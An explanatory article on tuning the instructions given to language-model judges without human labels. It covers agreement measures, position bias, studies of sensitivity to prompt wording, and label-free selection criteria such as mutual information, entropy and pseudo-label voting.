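# Tuning the instructions of language model judges without human labels

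## What is an evaluation prompt, and why tune it without human labels?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Developers give it a summary or a chatbot's reply and ask how good it is, or give it two and ask which is better. A model used this way is called a *judge*. Judges are now a standard way to evaluate other language models, mostly because they cost far less than people and open-ended writing has no answer key.

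An evaluation prompt, or *judge prompt*, is the instruction given to a language model judge. Its wording affects the verdicts, even between versions that a human reader would take to mean the same thing, so it makes sense to try several and keep the best. Normally that means comparing the verdicts under each version with people's verdicts. Since 2024, however, researchers have proposed ways to choose the wording using texts that nobody has rated. It is hard to know whether wording chosen this way brings the judge's verdicts any closer to people's.

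### A judge prompt and its parts

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, used a template with slots for a source text, two summaries, a question and an answer. Filled in with an invented news item, it might look like this:

> Source text: The council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to close the Mill Road library in June. Borrowers can use the central branch, two miles away.
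>
> Summary A: The Mill Road library will close in June after a 7–2 council vote.
>
> Summary B: Council voted. Two miles to the central branch, library June.
>
> Question: Compare the two summaries for coherence. A coherent summary gives the main points in a clear order. Reply with one letter, A or B, for the better summary.
>
> Answer:

The judge completes the last line with a letter. If the model exposes its probabilities, the verdict is whichever letter is likelier.

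The judge prompt here is the text after "Question". Tuning may change its wording, its account of what coherence involves, and the form of the answer. The source text and the summaries must stay the same because they are being evaluated. The quality being judged must also stay the same. Zhou and colleagues, for example, told the model that wrote their paraphrases not to change the quality's name. Some searches also alter the scoring scale, the order of the components or the worked examples, as *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes.

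The instruction a search starts from is the *seed prompt*, and each rewording it considers is a *candidate prompt*. Rewording an instruction can change its criteria. Under Zhou and colleagues' seed prompt for relevance, the judge had to mark a summary down for omitting key facts or adding irrelevant ones. Under the rewording their search selected, the judge had to choose the summary that best matches the article's main points in similar language. The explicit penalties are gone, so the standard is arguably slightly different.

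### Comparing two texts or scoring one

The library example is *pairwise* judging, in which the judge sees two texts and picks one. In *pointwise* judging, it scores a single text. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes prompts of both kinds for judging coherence. Its pointwise prompt asks for a whole number from 1 (very low) to 5 (excellent).

Pointwise judging takes fewer calls to the judge than pairwise judging. SummEval, a benchmark of news articles with human ratings, has 16 machine-written summaries per article. Scoring them takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons with a sorting algorithm. Sorting relies on transitivity, which means that if the judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it should also prefer X to Z.

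The extra calls often improve the judgments. With GPT-4-turbo judging coherence on SummEval, Liu and colleagues' pairwise method reached a correlation with human ratings of 0.53, against 0.44 for direct scoring. But with the small model Mistral 7B judging factual consistency, direct scoring did better, 0.37 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people having given 86.7% of the summaries the top score, which left most pairs without a real winner.

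### Measuring agreement with people

*Human agreement* is how closely a judge's verdicts match human ratings of the same texts. Kleinkop and colleagues distinguish it from the wider question of whether a model behaves safely.

Suppose an article has five summaries, P to T, and both the judge and a group of people compare all ten pairs. The verdicts below are invented.

| Shown first (A) | Shown second (B) | People | Judge |
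|---|---|---|---|
| Q | P | B | A |
| P | R | A | A |
| P | S | A | A |
| T | P | B | B |
| Q | R | A | A |
| S | Q | B | B |
| Q | T | A | A |
| R | S | A | A |
| T | R | B | A |
| T | S | B | A |

*Accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the two columns match: 7 of 10, or 0.7.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for matches that would happen by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

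$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

People answered A 50% of the time, and the judge answered A 80% of the time. Two raters answering at random at those rates would both say A on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pairs and both say B on 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The chance agreement $p_e$ is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

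*Spearman correlation* compares rankings. Counting wins, people rank the summaries P, Q, R, S, T, while the judge ranks them Q, P, T, R, S. Four summaries are one place out and T is two places out, so the squared differences in rank, $d_i^2$, add up to 8. For $n$ texts without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6.$$

So the same ten verdicts give 0.7, 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the measure, and the gaps can be much wider. If people prefer the first text 90% of the time, a judge that always picks the first text has an accuracy of 0.9 and a kappa of zero. If people score four texts 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Spearman correlation is 1 even though none of the scores match. For this reason *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation as a first filter, then computes kappa and compares it with a baseline of 0.801, the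 kappa among human raters.

Published figures need the same care. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, using MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert preferences. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people on 84.9% of pairs but had a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but correcting for that would only lower 0.849 to 0.77. Much of the remaining gap is probably there because the accuracy figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them.

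People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three people rated dialogue replies. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters), was 0.79 for fluency but 0.65 for coverage. A judge whose agreement with people on coverage is below 1 may therefore be no worse than another person.

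### Position bias

In all three of the judge's mistakes in the table, people preferred the second text and the judge picked the first. This is *position bias*, a tendency to prefer a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for the text in position A was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

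The direction of position bias can vary even for one model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). On SummEval, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 329 pairs on which the same model's verdicts were biased, and in 273 of them it favoured the second text. The task and the prompt evidently matter as well as the model, which is one reason to hope that a better prompt could help. Position bias also occurs in pointwise judging, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for it by rearranging the score options and the criteria in the prompt.

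### The tuning problem

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be unlabelled items, each a source text with two candidate texts. Let $\mathcal{I} = \{I_1, \dots, I_M\}$ be the set of candidate prompts, with $I_1$ the seed. Write $J_I(x)$ for the judge's verdict on $x$ under prompt $I$, and $H(x)$ for the verdict people would give. If $T$ is one of the agreement measures above, the human agreement of a prompt is

$$A(I) = T\big(\{(J_I(x_i),\, H(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\big).$$

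The goal is to find the prompt $I^* = \arg\max_{I \in \mathcal{I}} A(I)$, but computing it requires $H$. A label-free method instead uses a *label-free criterion* $C(I)$, a number it can compute without $H$, and returns $\hat{I} = \arg\max_{I \in \mathcal{I}} C(I)$. For instance, in Zhou and colleagues' method, $C$ is higher when the judge's choices are split more evenly between A and B.

Success then depends on *proxy validity*, the degree to which ranking prompts by $C$ also ranks them by $A$. One can check this with a rank correlation over all the candidates, or by measuring the agreement lost in the search, $A(I^*) - A(\hat{I})$. The two checks can disagree sharply. If a criterion orders 24 of 25 prompts correctly but puts the worst one at the top, the Spearman correlation between $C$ and $A$ is still 0.77, yet the search returns the worst prompt.

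However $C$ is designed, linking it to $A(I)$ requires an assumption about people, the judge, or both. If people reversed all their verdicts, $A(I)$ would change completely, but a criterion computed only from models' answers would stay the same. For balance, the assumption is that people would choose each position about half the time when pairs arrive in random order. That assumption is quite safe, but we can't infer from it which texts people would choose.

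### Why the labels may be missing

People usually cite cost as the reason to avoid human labels. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite rates of up to 500 dollars an hour for an expert oncologist, and point out that checking a judge against people brings back the expense the judge was meant to avoid. The writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) earned 10 dollars for each set of nine texts they scored. Ordinary annotators are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label on a TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents, compared with 0.1 cents for a label from GPT-5.2.

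At these prices, cost is a weaker argument against human labels than it first looks. A person's preference between two summaries does not depend on the judge prompt, so the same labelled set can be used to test every candidate prompt. At 8.3 cents each, 2,400 labels cost about 200 dollars. The real bill would be higher, because comparing summaries takes longer than reading a comment. Even so, cost alone seems a poor reason to collect no labels when an ordinary reader can do the work, though it is a much better reason in medicine or law.

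Sometimes the labels do not exist yet. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that needs a reasonable prompt to launch a text classifier before it has a large labelled set.

Labels can also go out of date. Kleinkop and colleagues use the term *judge drift* for what happens when a fixed judge agrees less with the people it is meant to match as users, policies or the mix of cases change. Ratings collected under last year's policy may not fit this year's. Label-free tuning doesn't solve this problem, because a criterion computed from the judge's own answers contains no information about whether the policy has changed. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who take shifting expectations as a reason to keep people involved.

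Unlabelled texts, on the other hand, are rarely scarce, because the systems being evaluated produce them. Pairing these texts gives many more comparisons. Zhou and colleagues assessed each prompt on 2,400 ordered pairs, which came from ten SummEval articles with 16 summaries each. They remark that the bottleneck is annotation rather than inputs. However, because the pairs come from only ten articles, they carry less information than 2,400 independent pairs would.

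### What counts as "without labels"

A tuning method is label-free if no human rating of the texts goes into choosing the prompt. That leaves several things a criterion can use:

- statistics of the judge's own answers, such as how often it picks the first text or how confident it is;
- consistency, such as whether the verdict survives when the two texts change places (*order-swap consistency*) or whether the preferences are transitive;
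- *consensus*, meaning agreement among several judges or among several prompts for one judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewrote the parts of a scoring guide on which five judges disagreed most;
- another model's preferences. Wu and colleagues had a judge choose between the outputs of competing prompts, although the prompts they tuned were for tasks such as multiple-choice reasoning and not for judging;
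- constructed examples, where somebody makes one text worse on purpose and so knows the right verdict.

The last of these is a borderline case because it does supply a correct answer, though the answer comes from how the example was constructed and not from a rater. Han and Kim wrote 30 texts that were clearly good or clearly bad and used them to screen their judges before the experiment.

Methods that ask people for even a few labels fall outside the definition. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with no labels but then pick a small, varied set of texts for people to label and revise the prompt to fit those labels. A method still meets the definition if human ratings are used only afterwards to check whether the search worked, as Zhou and colleagues and Han and Kim did.

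Tuning without human labels still depends on people, who chose coherence as the quality to measure and wrote the seed prompt that defines it. Han and Kim started from the guidelines that the benchmarks had issued for human annotation, so the judges began with much the same instructions as the people they would later be compared with. A seed prompt of that quality already reflects a good deal of human judgement. If the seed prompt is written hastily, the search has no ratings that could reveal what its author left out.

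## How much does rewording the instruction change the verdicts?

Searching over paraphrases of an instruction can help only to the extent that the paraphrases lead to different verdicts. Several studies from 2026 found that rewording changes verdicts, sometimes on a quarter of the items or more. But some of those verdicts would have changed anyway if the researchers had run the same prompt again, and verdicts can change a lot without matching people's any better or worse.

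### Five wordings of one instruction

The broadest test of paraphrases is *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), from the freelancing company Upwork. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each of a set of existing judge prompts for rating dialogue, answers to questions, summaries and other texts. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, then judged texts from 12 datasets using the original and all four paraphrases. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to almost zero.

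In one pair of prompts, the judge must decide whether a response is "understandable" under the original and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the paraphrase. Subasic and colleagues checked that such pairs were equivalent with a sentence-similarity model, which gave an average similarity of 0.93. They also asked three people per pair whether both prompts required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. That rating is high, but paired prompts may still differ in meaning. A response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge that is stricter under the paraphrase may just be following the instruction.

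They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, treating the five wordings as five raters. The average in their results table is 0.40, though their text gives 0.24 as the main result. Both are far below the 0.89 they got from running the same prompt five times. When people followed the reworded instructions, their agreement was 0.80. The judges' verdicts were most consistent across wordings when checking whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied (0.69) and least consistent when rating the overall quality of dialogue (0.26).

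For yes/no questions, these kappas probably overstate the problem. The original prompt gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. If nearly all the answers are "yes", chance agreement is high, so a few changed verdicts are enough to lower kappa. Subasic and colleagues also report a raw overlap of 0.32 for these questions and don't reconcile it with the 94.7%. On longer scales, the original prompt matched the majority score in 44.0% of cases, and on 41% of items no score had a majority. Some of those disagreements will be small, but Fleiss' kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as just as far apart as a 1 and a 10.

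The wording also affected how the judges ranked systems. When they ranked four models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, but none changed on one of the dialogue datasets. It is hard to predict which paraphrases will change the verdicts, because more similar prompts did not give more similar verdicts, and none of the six wording features the researchers examined, such as the role assigned to the judge, reliably raised agreement between models.

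### Some verdicts change on a rerun

Even at temperature zero, a model running on a provider's servers can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how often this happens and how much changing the instructions adds to the variation. GPT-4.1 compared the same pairs of answers, written by two models, to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. It judged each pair in both orders under eight versions of the instructions, with two or three runs of each version.

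| Change to the default instructions | Outcomes that changed | Excess over reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 21.2% | – |
| Add a sentence calling the task coding assistance | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy ahead of other criteria | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Ask for the verdict alone, without reasoning | 41.6% | 28.2 |

The outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) changed on 23.3% of prompts, but most of those changes are noise. Without the reruns, one would attribute all of them to the sentence about coding assistance.

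To see how the correction works, take a single item. Let $p_k$ be the probability of verdict $k$ under one prompt and $q_k$ its probability under another. Two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, and a run of each prompt disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k q_k$. Yorke subtracts the average rerun disagreement of the two prompts from the disagreement between them:

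$$E = \Big(1 - \sum_k p_k q_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big) + \Big(1 - \sum_k q_k^2\Big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

Suppose a judge picks text A 80% of the time under both wordings. Two runs then disagree 32% of the time, whether they use the same wording or different ones, so the excess $E$ is correctly zero. Without reruns, a researcher would attribute all of that disagreement to the change in wording.

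However, the correction makes moderate shifts in probability look small. If the second wording lowers the chance of picking A from 80% to 60%, the excess is only 0.04, because the difference in probabilities is squared. A small excess can therefore mean either that the wording completely reverses a few verdicts or that it moderately shifts the probabilities of many.

The change behind the 28.2 points in the last row was much more than a paraphrase, so a search over paraphrases would often not find a similar effect. The shorter instructions also dropped the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and corrects mistakes. Most of the changed outcomes became ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of all outcomes. The sentence about coding assistance is closer to a rewording, but it is false for the 247 mathematics prompts. On the coding prompts, where it is true, the excess was 2.2 points,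 which is not distinguishable from zero.

The 21.2% is probably high for a rerun because Yorke chose two models that were almost equally good, so many of the comparisons were close.

### Twenty-five judges, with the noise removed

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, made the same kind of correction for 25 judges. They took 880 items from datasets with human labels and wrote five instructions for each of four tasks. They ran each judge on each item with two of the five instructions, twice per instruction. One pair for the factuality task was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

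Their score is the share of verdicts that match across the two wordings, minus the share that match when the same prompt runs again. It is Yorke's excess with the sign reversed.

| Task | Verdict | Items | Judges included | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality of a statement | yes or no | 250 | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference between responses | A or B | 130 | 20 | −0.045 |
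| Relevance of passages | A or B | 250 | 24 | −0.034 |

Rewording the instruction changed about 18 more coherence ratings per hundred than a rerun did, but only three to six more verdicts per hundred on the other tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 0.02, or two per hundred, as the smallest difference that mattered. After they accounted for several judges coming from the same company, only the differences for coherence and factuality were clearly larger than that.

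Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) shrank the score to −0.074. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point.

They left out any judge whose agreement with itself on a task was below 0.90, because the subtraction makes noisy judges look stable. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, changed 38% of its coherence ratings under a new wording and 33% on a rerun. Its score was just −0.054, but that doesn't show that it is insensitive to wording or reliable.

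The evidence that the wordings are equivalent is weaker here than in the work by Subasic and colleagues. An automated check confirmed that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers with the same meanings, but no person or independent model rated the pairs. This matters because an earlier version of the benchmark included a factuality question in which "no" meant the text was accurate, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. The current version removes that question and prints all 20 instructions, so readers can at least check them.

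### Two more estimates

*The Coin Flip Judge?* includes a small test of two prompt templates on ten questions, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. Each judge compared the same two answers to each question 20 times under each template. Switching templates changed which answer won most of the trials in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, or 25%. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 20 is about 11% to 47%, which is too narrow because the same ten questions are counted once for each judge.

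Taking a majority of 20 trials removes much of the variation between reruns, but not all of it. In the paper's simulation, a majority of 20 matches a majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so chance might account for one or two of the five changes. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it wasn't purely a rewording.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found a much larger effect in safety testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 12 judge prompts to classify six models' responses to 400 harmful requests as harmful or safe. Changing only the surface wording of the prompt moved the share of responses judged harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points. Zhang did not rerun the prompts for comparison, but noise is an unlikely explanation because reruns change verdicts in both directions and the changes mostly cancel in the total. In Yorke's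 study, a rerun changed a fifth of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only about one point.

The 20.1-point change was the largest Zhang saw, not a typical one. The effect also depended on the subject. Across all 12 prompts, the share of "harmful" verdicts varied by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact of rigid scoring?

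*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Seven models answered benchmark questions under 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when it was scored with a rigid method that compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, because the rigid method had often missed correct answers that were in a different form.

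This is a good argument about the models that take tests, but Hua and colleagues varied the questions and not the judge's instruction, so it doesn't show that judges are insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that replacing rigid scoring with a judge leaves open how much the judge's verdicts depend on its prompt.

A version of the objection could still apply to judges. If a reworded instruction makes a judge reply in a form the software can't read, the researchers may record a changed verdict even though the judgment is the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues count unreadable replies as disagreements. But on coherence, where they found the largest effect, fewer than 1% of any judge's replies were unreadable, so formatting can't explain that result.

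Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by using several judges. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a system on human ratings to predict which of ten models will be reliable on a given text. The system then averages the scores of the best few. They also tested how well it withstands slight changes to the prompt. But choosing the same judges after such a change would be weak evidence that the verdicts are stable. The system bases its predictions on features of the texts, such as length and topic, which stay the same when somebody rewords the instruction, so it could choose the same judges and still get different scores from them.

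### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Newer and larger models are probably less sensitive to rewording, but not reliably so. In the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B changed 33% of its coherence ratings and 12% of its factuality verdicts when the wording changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much newer model, changed 16% and 2%. Yet Llama 4 Scout, also newer than Llama 3 8B, changed 36% of its coherence ratings. Size didn't help consistently within the Qwen3 family either. The models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored −0.032, −0.004 and −0.036 on relevance. The 25 judges include no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies.

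Subasic and colleagues suggest that newer models have the same problem, citing a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. But their figures measure how much the two models agree with each other, not how consistent either model's verdicts are when the wording changes.

The task seems to matter at least as much as the model, and wording has little influence when a strong judge is given the right answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions were correct, with the right answer supplied. They compared a minimal prompt with two more detailed ones that included examples, which is a bigger change than a paraphrase. On average, only 2.5% of verdicts differed between prompts. Changing the amount of reasoning instead altered 2.0%, so part of the 2.5% may be noise.

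### Changed verdicts and changed agreement with people

These findings don't directly measure how much a search could gain, because that depends on how much the judge's *agreement with humans* varies between prompts, which can be much less than the verdicts vary.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs under two wordings of its instruction, and the verdicts differ on 20 pairs. If people always have a preference, exactly one wording matches their preference on each of those 20. If the first wording is right on 11 and the second on 9, their accuracies differ by only two percentage points. More generally, if $b$ is the share of pairs on which only the first wording matches people and $c$ is the share on which only the second does, the verdicts differ on $b + c$ of the pairs, while accuracy differs by $b - c$.

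In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, accuracy differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points between prompts, but the kind of mistake changed considerably. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the judges' errors under the minimal prompt and 52.4% under the most detailed one. The accuracy figures are based partly on the judges' own consensus, so they are less independent than figures based on human labels would be.

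Subasic and colleagues compared the scores from their five wordings with human ratings on three datasets. The correlations below are for the original prompt, whichever wording did best, and the average score across all five.

| Dataset | Original | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

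Picking the best of the five wordings gained at most 0.02, even with human ratings to guide the choice. When Subasic and colleagues resampled the data, they could not tell which wording was best. Averaging the scores from all five gained considerably more. Part of that gain may come from averaging itself, which produces finer-grained scores, and they did not compare it with averaging repeated runs of one prompt. Still, combining wordings looks better than choosing one on these datasets.

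A rough calculation shows what a label-free search could expect. Suppose human agreement has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across $M$ candidate prompts, and its correlation with the label-free criterion is $r$. If both are normally distributed, the selected prompt beats the average candidate by

$$r\,\sigma\,e_M,$$

where $e_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.97 for 25 prompts. With $\sigma = 0.02$, which is generous given the table above, a perfect criterion would gain about 0.04 and one with $r = 0.5$ about 0.02. Trying more prompts helps only slowly: with 100 candidates, $e_M$ is still just 2.5.

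The spread may be larger elsewhere, since five wordings are a small sample and all three datasets involved scoring texts rather than choosing between pairs. Zhang's 20-point shift in harmful verdicts could easily change how well a judge agrees with people. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) used a design that can measure this effect. It compared verdicts under 90 prompts, written by people and language models, with official human labels for search results. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama-3 8B, a small model by today's standards, agreed with people more under some paraphrases than others.

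Larger changes to a prompt can help more than paraphrasing it. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated how toxic sentences were, their agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.910 under the minimal prompt to 0.941 under the most detailed one. But the detailed prompt included examples chosen using human ratings, so a search without labels could not have produced it.

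## What can a model's own answers say about which prompt is better?

A label-free search gains little unless its criterion correlates well with human agreement. Researchers proposed several criteria between 2021 and 2023, when the usual task was choosing a classification prompt, such as one for deciding whether a film review is positive. Most of these criteria are statistics of a model's answers to unlabelled texts, and later work on judge prompts drew on them. Classification datasets come with correct answers, so researchers could easily check the criteria afterwards, and on the models of the time, higher-scoring prompts were often more accurate.

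### Three prompts and four comparisons

Suppose a judge compares four pairs of texts under each of three prompts. The scores in the last three columns are in bits.

| Prompt | Probability of A for each pair | Verdicts | Global entropy | Local entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | A, B, A, B | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | A, A, A, A | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
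| 3 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 | A, B, A, B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

Under prompt 1, the judge is confident, and its answer depends on the texts. Under prompt 2, it leans towards A whatever the texts are. Under prompt 3, it gives the same verdicts as under prompt 1, but with confidence barely above chance.

All three scores use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For probabilities $p(y)$ over the possible answers $y$,

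$$h(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

With two answers, the entropy is 0 bits when one of them is certain and 1 bit when they are equally likely.

### Mutual information

The mutual information between a text and an answer is the amount by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, proposed choosing the prompt for which it is highest. If $p_I(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to text $x$ under prompt $I$, the score over $N$ texts is

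$$C_{\mathrm{MI}}(I) = h\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_I(\cdot \mid x_i)\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h\big(p_I(\cdot \mid x_i)\big).$$

The first term is high when the model's probabilities, averaged over all the texts, are spread evenly across the answers, and the second is low when the model is confident about each text. For prompt 1, the average probability of A is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The answer for each text has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

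Sorensen and colleagues use calibration to explain why mutual information would predict accuracy. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. They estimated that GPT-3 had passed over its training data 1.57 times on average, and they cited evidence that networks trained for about one pass are well calibrated. But calibration is a reason to prefer the prompt with higher confidence, not the one with higher mutual information. A calibrated model would be right 60% of the time under prompt 2 and 55% under prompt 3, yet prompt 3 has the higher mutual information. To justify using mutual information, one also has to assume that a model leaning the same way on every text is probably biased.

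Sorensen and colleagues tested the score on eight datasets, using 20 handwritten prompts for each and eight models with 124 million to 175 billion parameters. Some prompts posed the question as a conversation between friends, and others as Python code. With the largest model, GPT-3 175B, the selected prompt beat the average prompt on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, its accuracy was 90% of the way from the average prompt's accuracy to the best prompt's. Two unlabelled texts were enough to pick a prompt well above average.

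The smaller models did worse, especially on two datasets where hardly any prompt beat guessing. Even with GPT-3 175B, accuracy on those two datasets would have dropped sharply without one particular prompt. As a precaution, Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers from the five highest-scoring prompts. That did at least as well as combining all 20 on every dataset but one, with a quarter of the computation. They also warn that high mutual information does not guarantee high accuracy.

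### Global and local entropy

A year earlier, in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had studied a different problem, how best to order the few worked examples in a prompt. Four examples have 24 possible orders. On sentiment classification, some orders gave an accuracy above 85% and others were close to guessing.

Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every text the same label. Lu and colleagues therefore scored each order by the entropy of the labels it produced, which they called *global entropy*:

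$$C_{\mathrm{GE}}(I) = h(\hat{p}_I), \qquad \hat{p}_I(y) = \text{the share of texts that receive answer } y.$$

Only the final answers count here, so global entropy is the same for prompts 1 and 3 in the table.

*Local entropy* is the average uncertainty of the individual answers, which is the second term of mutual information. Lu and colleagues chose the orders with the highest local entropy, because a model that is very confident about every text is probably malfunctioning. Sorensen and colleagues wanted it low. In the table, choosing by high local entropy would select prompt 3, and choosing by mutual information would select prompt 1.

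Oddly, both approaches worked. Across 11 datasets, Lu and colleagues reported an average relative improvement of 13% from global entropy and 9.6% from local entropy. Both approaches probably worked because small models often failed by confidently repeating one label. If a model answers A with 95% confidence every time, its local entropy is just 0.29 bits and its mutual information is zero, so both rules reject the prompt.

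The gains were much smaller with the largest model. With the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2, the four orders with the highest global entropy beat the average order by an average of 9.6 percentage points across the 11 datasets. Picking the best four with labels would have gained 14.8 points. With GPT-3 175B, the corresponding gains were 1.1 and 3.6 points. A better model evidently has fewer of the failures that global entropy can detect.

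Lu and colleagues had the model write its own texts and discarded the labels it attached to them, so they didn't even need a supply of unlabelled texts. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that this relies on the generated texts being spread evenly over the labels. If 90% of the texts are positive reviews, a perfect classifier has a global entropy of only 0.47 bits, so it scores lower than a coin flip.

Neither global entropy nor mutual information depends on whether the answers are correct. Suppose the correct verdicts in the table are A, B, A, B. If every answer under prompt 1 is reversed, the probabilities of A become 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero, but global entropy is still 1 and mutual information is still 0.53.

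### A vote over all the prompts

One way to catch a reversed prompt is to compare its answers with those of other prompts. In *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022) combined the answers from many prompts into a provisional label, or *pseudo-label*, for each text. They then chose the prompt whose answers matched the most pseudo-labels.

The procedure has three steps. The first is a filter. For each prompt, it adds up the gap in probability between the two likeliest answers to each text, then discards the group of prompts with the smaller gaps. The second step computes a pseudo-label from the set $\mathcal{P}$ of prompts that remain:

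$$\tilde{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{P}} \log p_I(y \mid x).$$

The last step scores each prompt by its *pseudo-accuracy*, the share of texts on which its answer equals $\tilde{y}(x)$. Liao and colleagues also tried averaging the plain probabilities and counting votes, which gave average accuracies of 62.7% and 63.0% over 11 tasks. The version with logarithms did best, at 63.5%.

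The published scores of nine prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another give a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between pseudo-accuracy and true accuracy. The prompt with the highest pseudo-accuracy also had the highest true accuracy. However, the pseudo-accuracies are too high, averaging 91% while the true accuracies average 81%. A small labelled set was less useful for choosing among these nine prompts, because five of them tied for first place on it, including both the best and the worst.

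A vote helps when prompts make different mistakes, but it can fail badly when they make the same ones. Liao and colleagues tested this by replacing some of their prompts with deliberately bad ones. The selected prompt beat the average candidate by 4.1 points when half the prompts were bad, but by only 0.5 points when 80% were.

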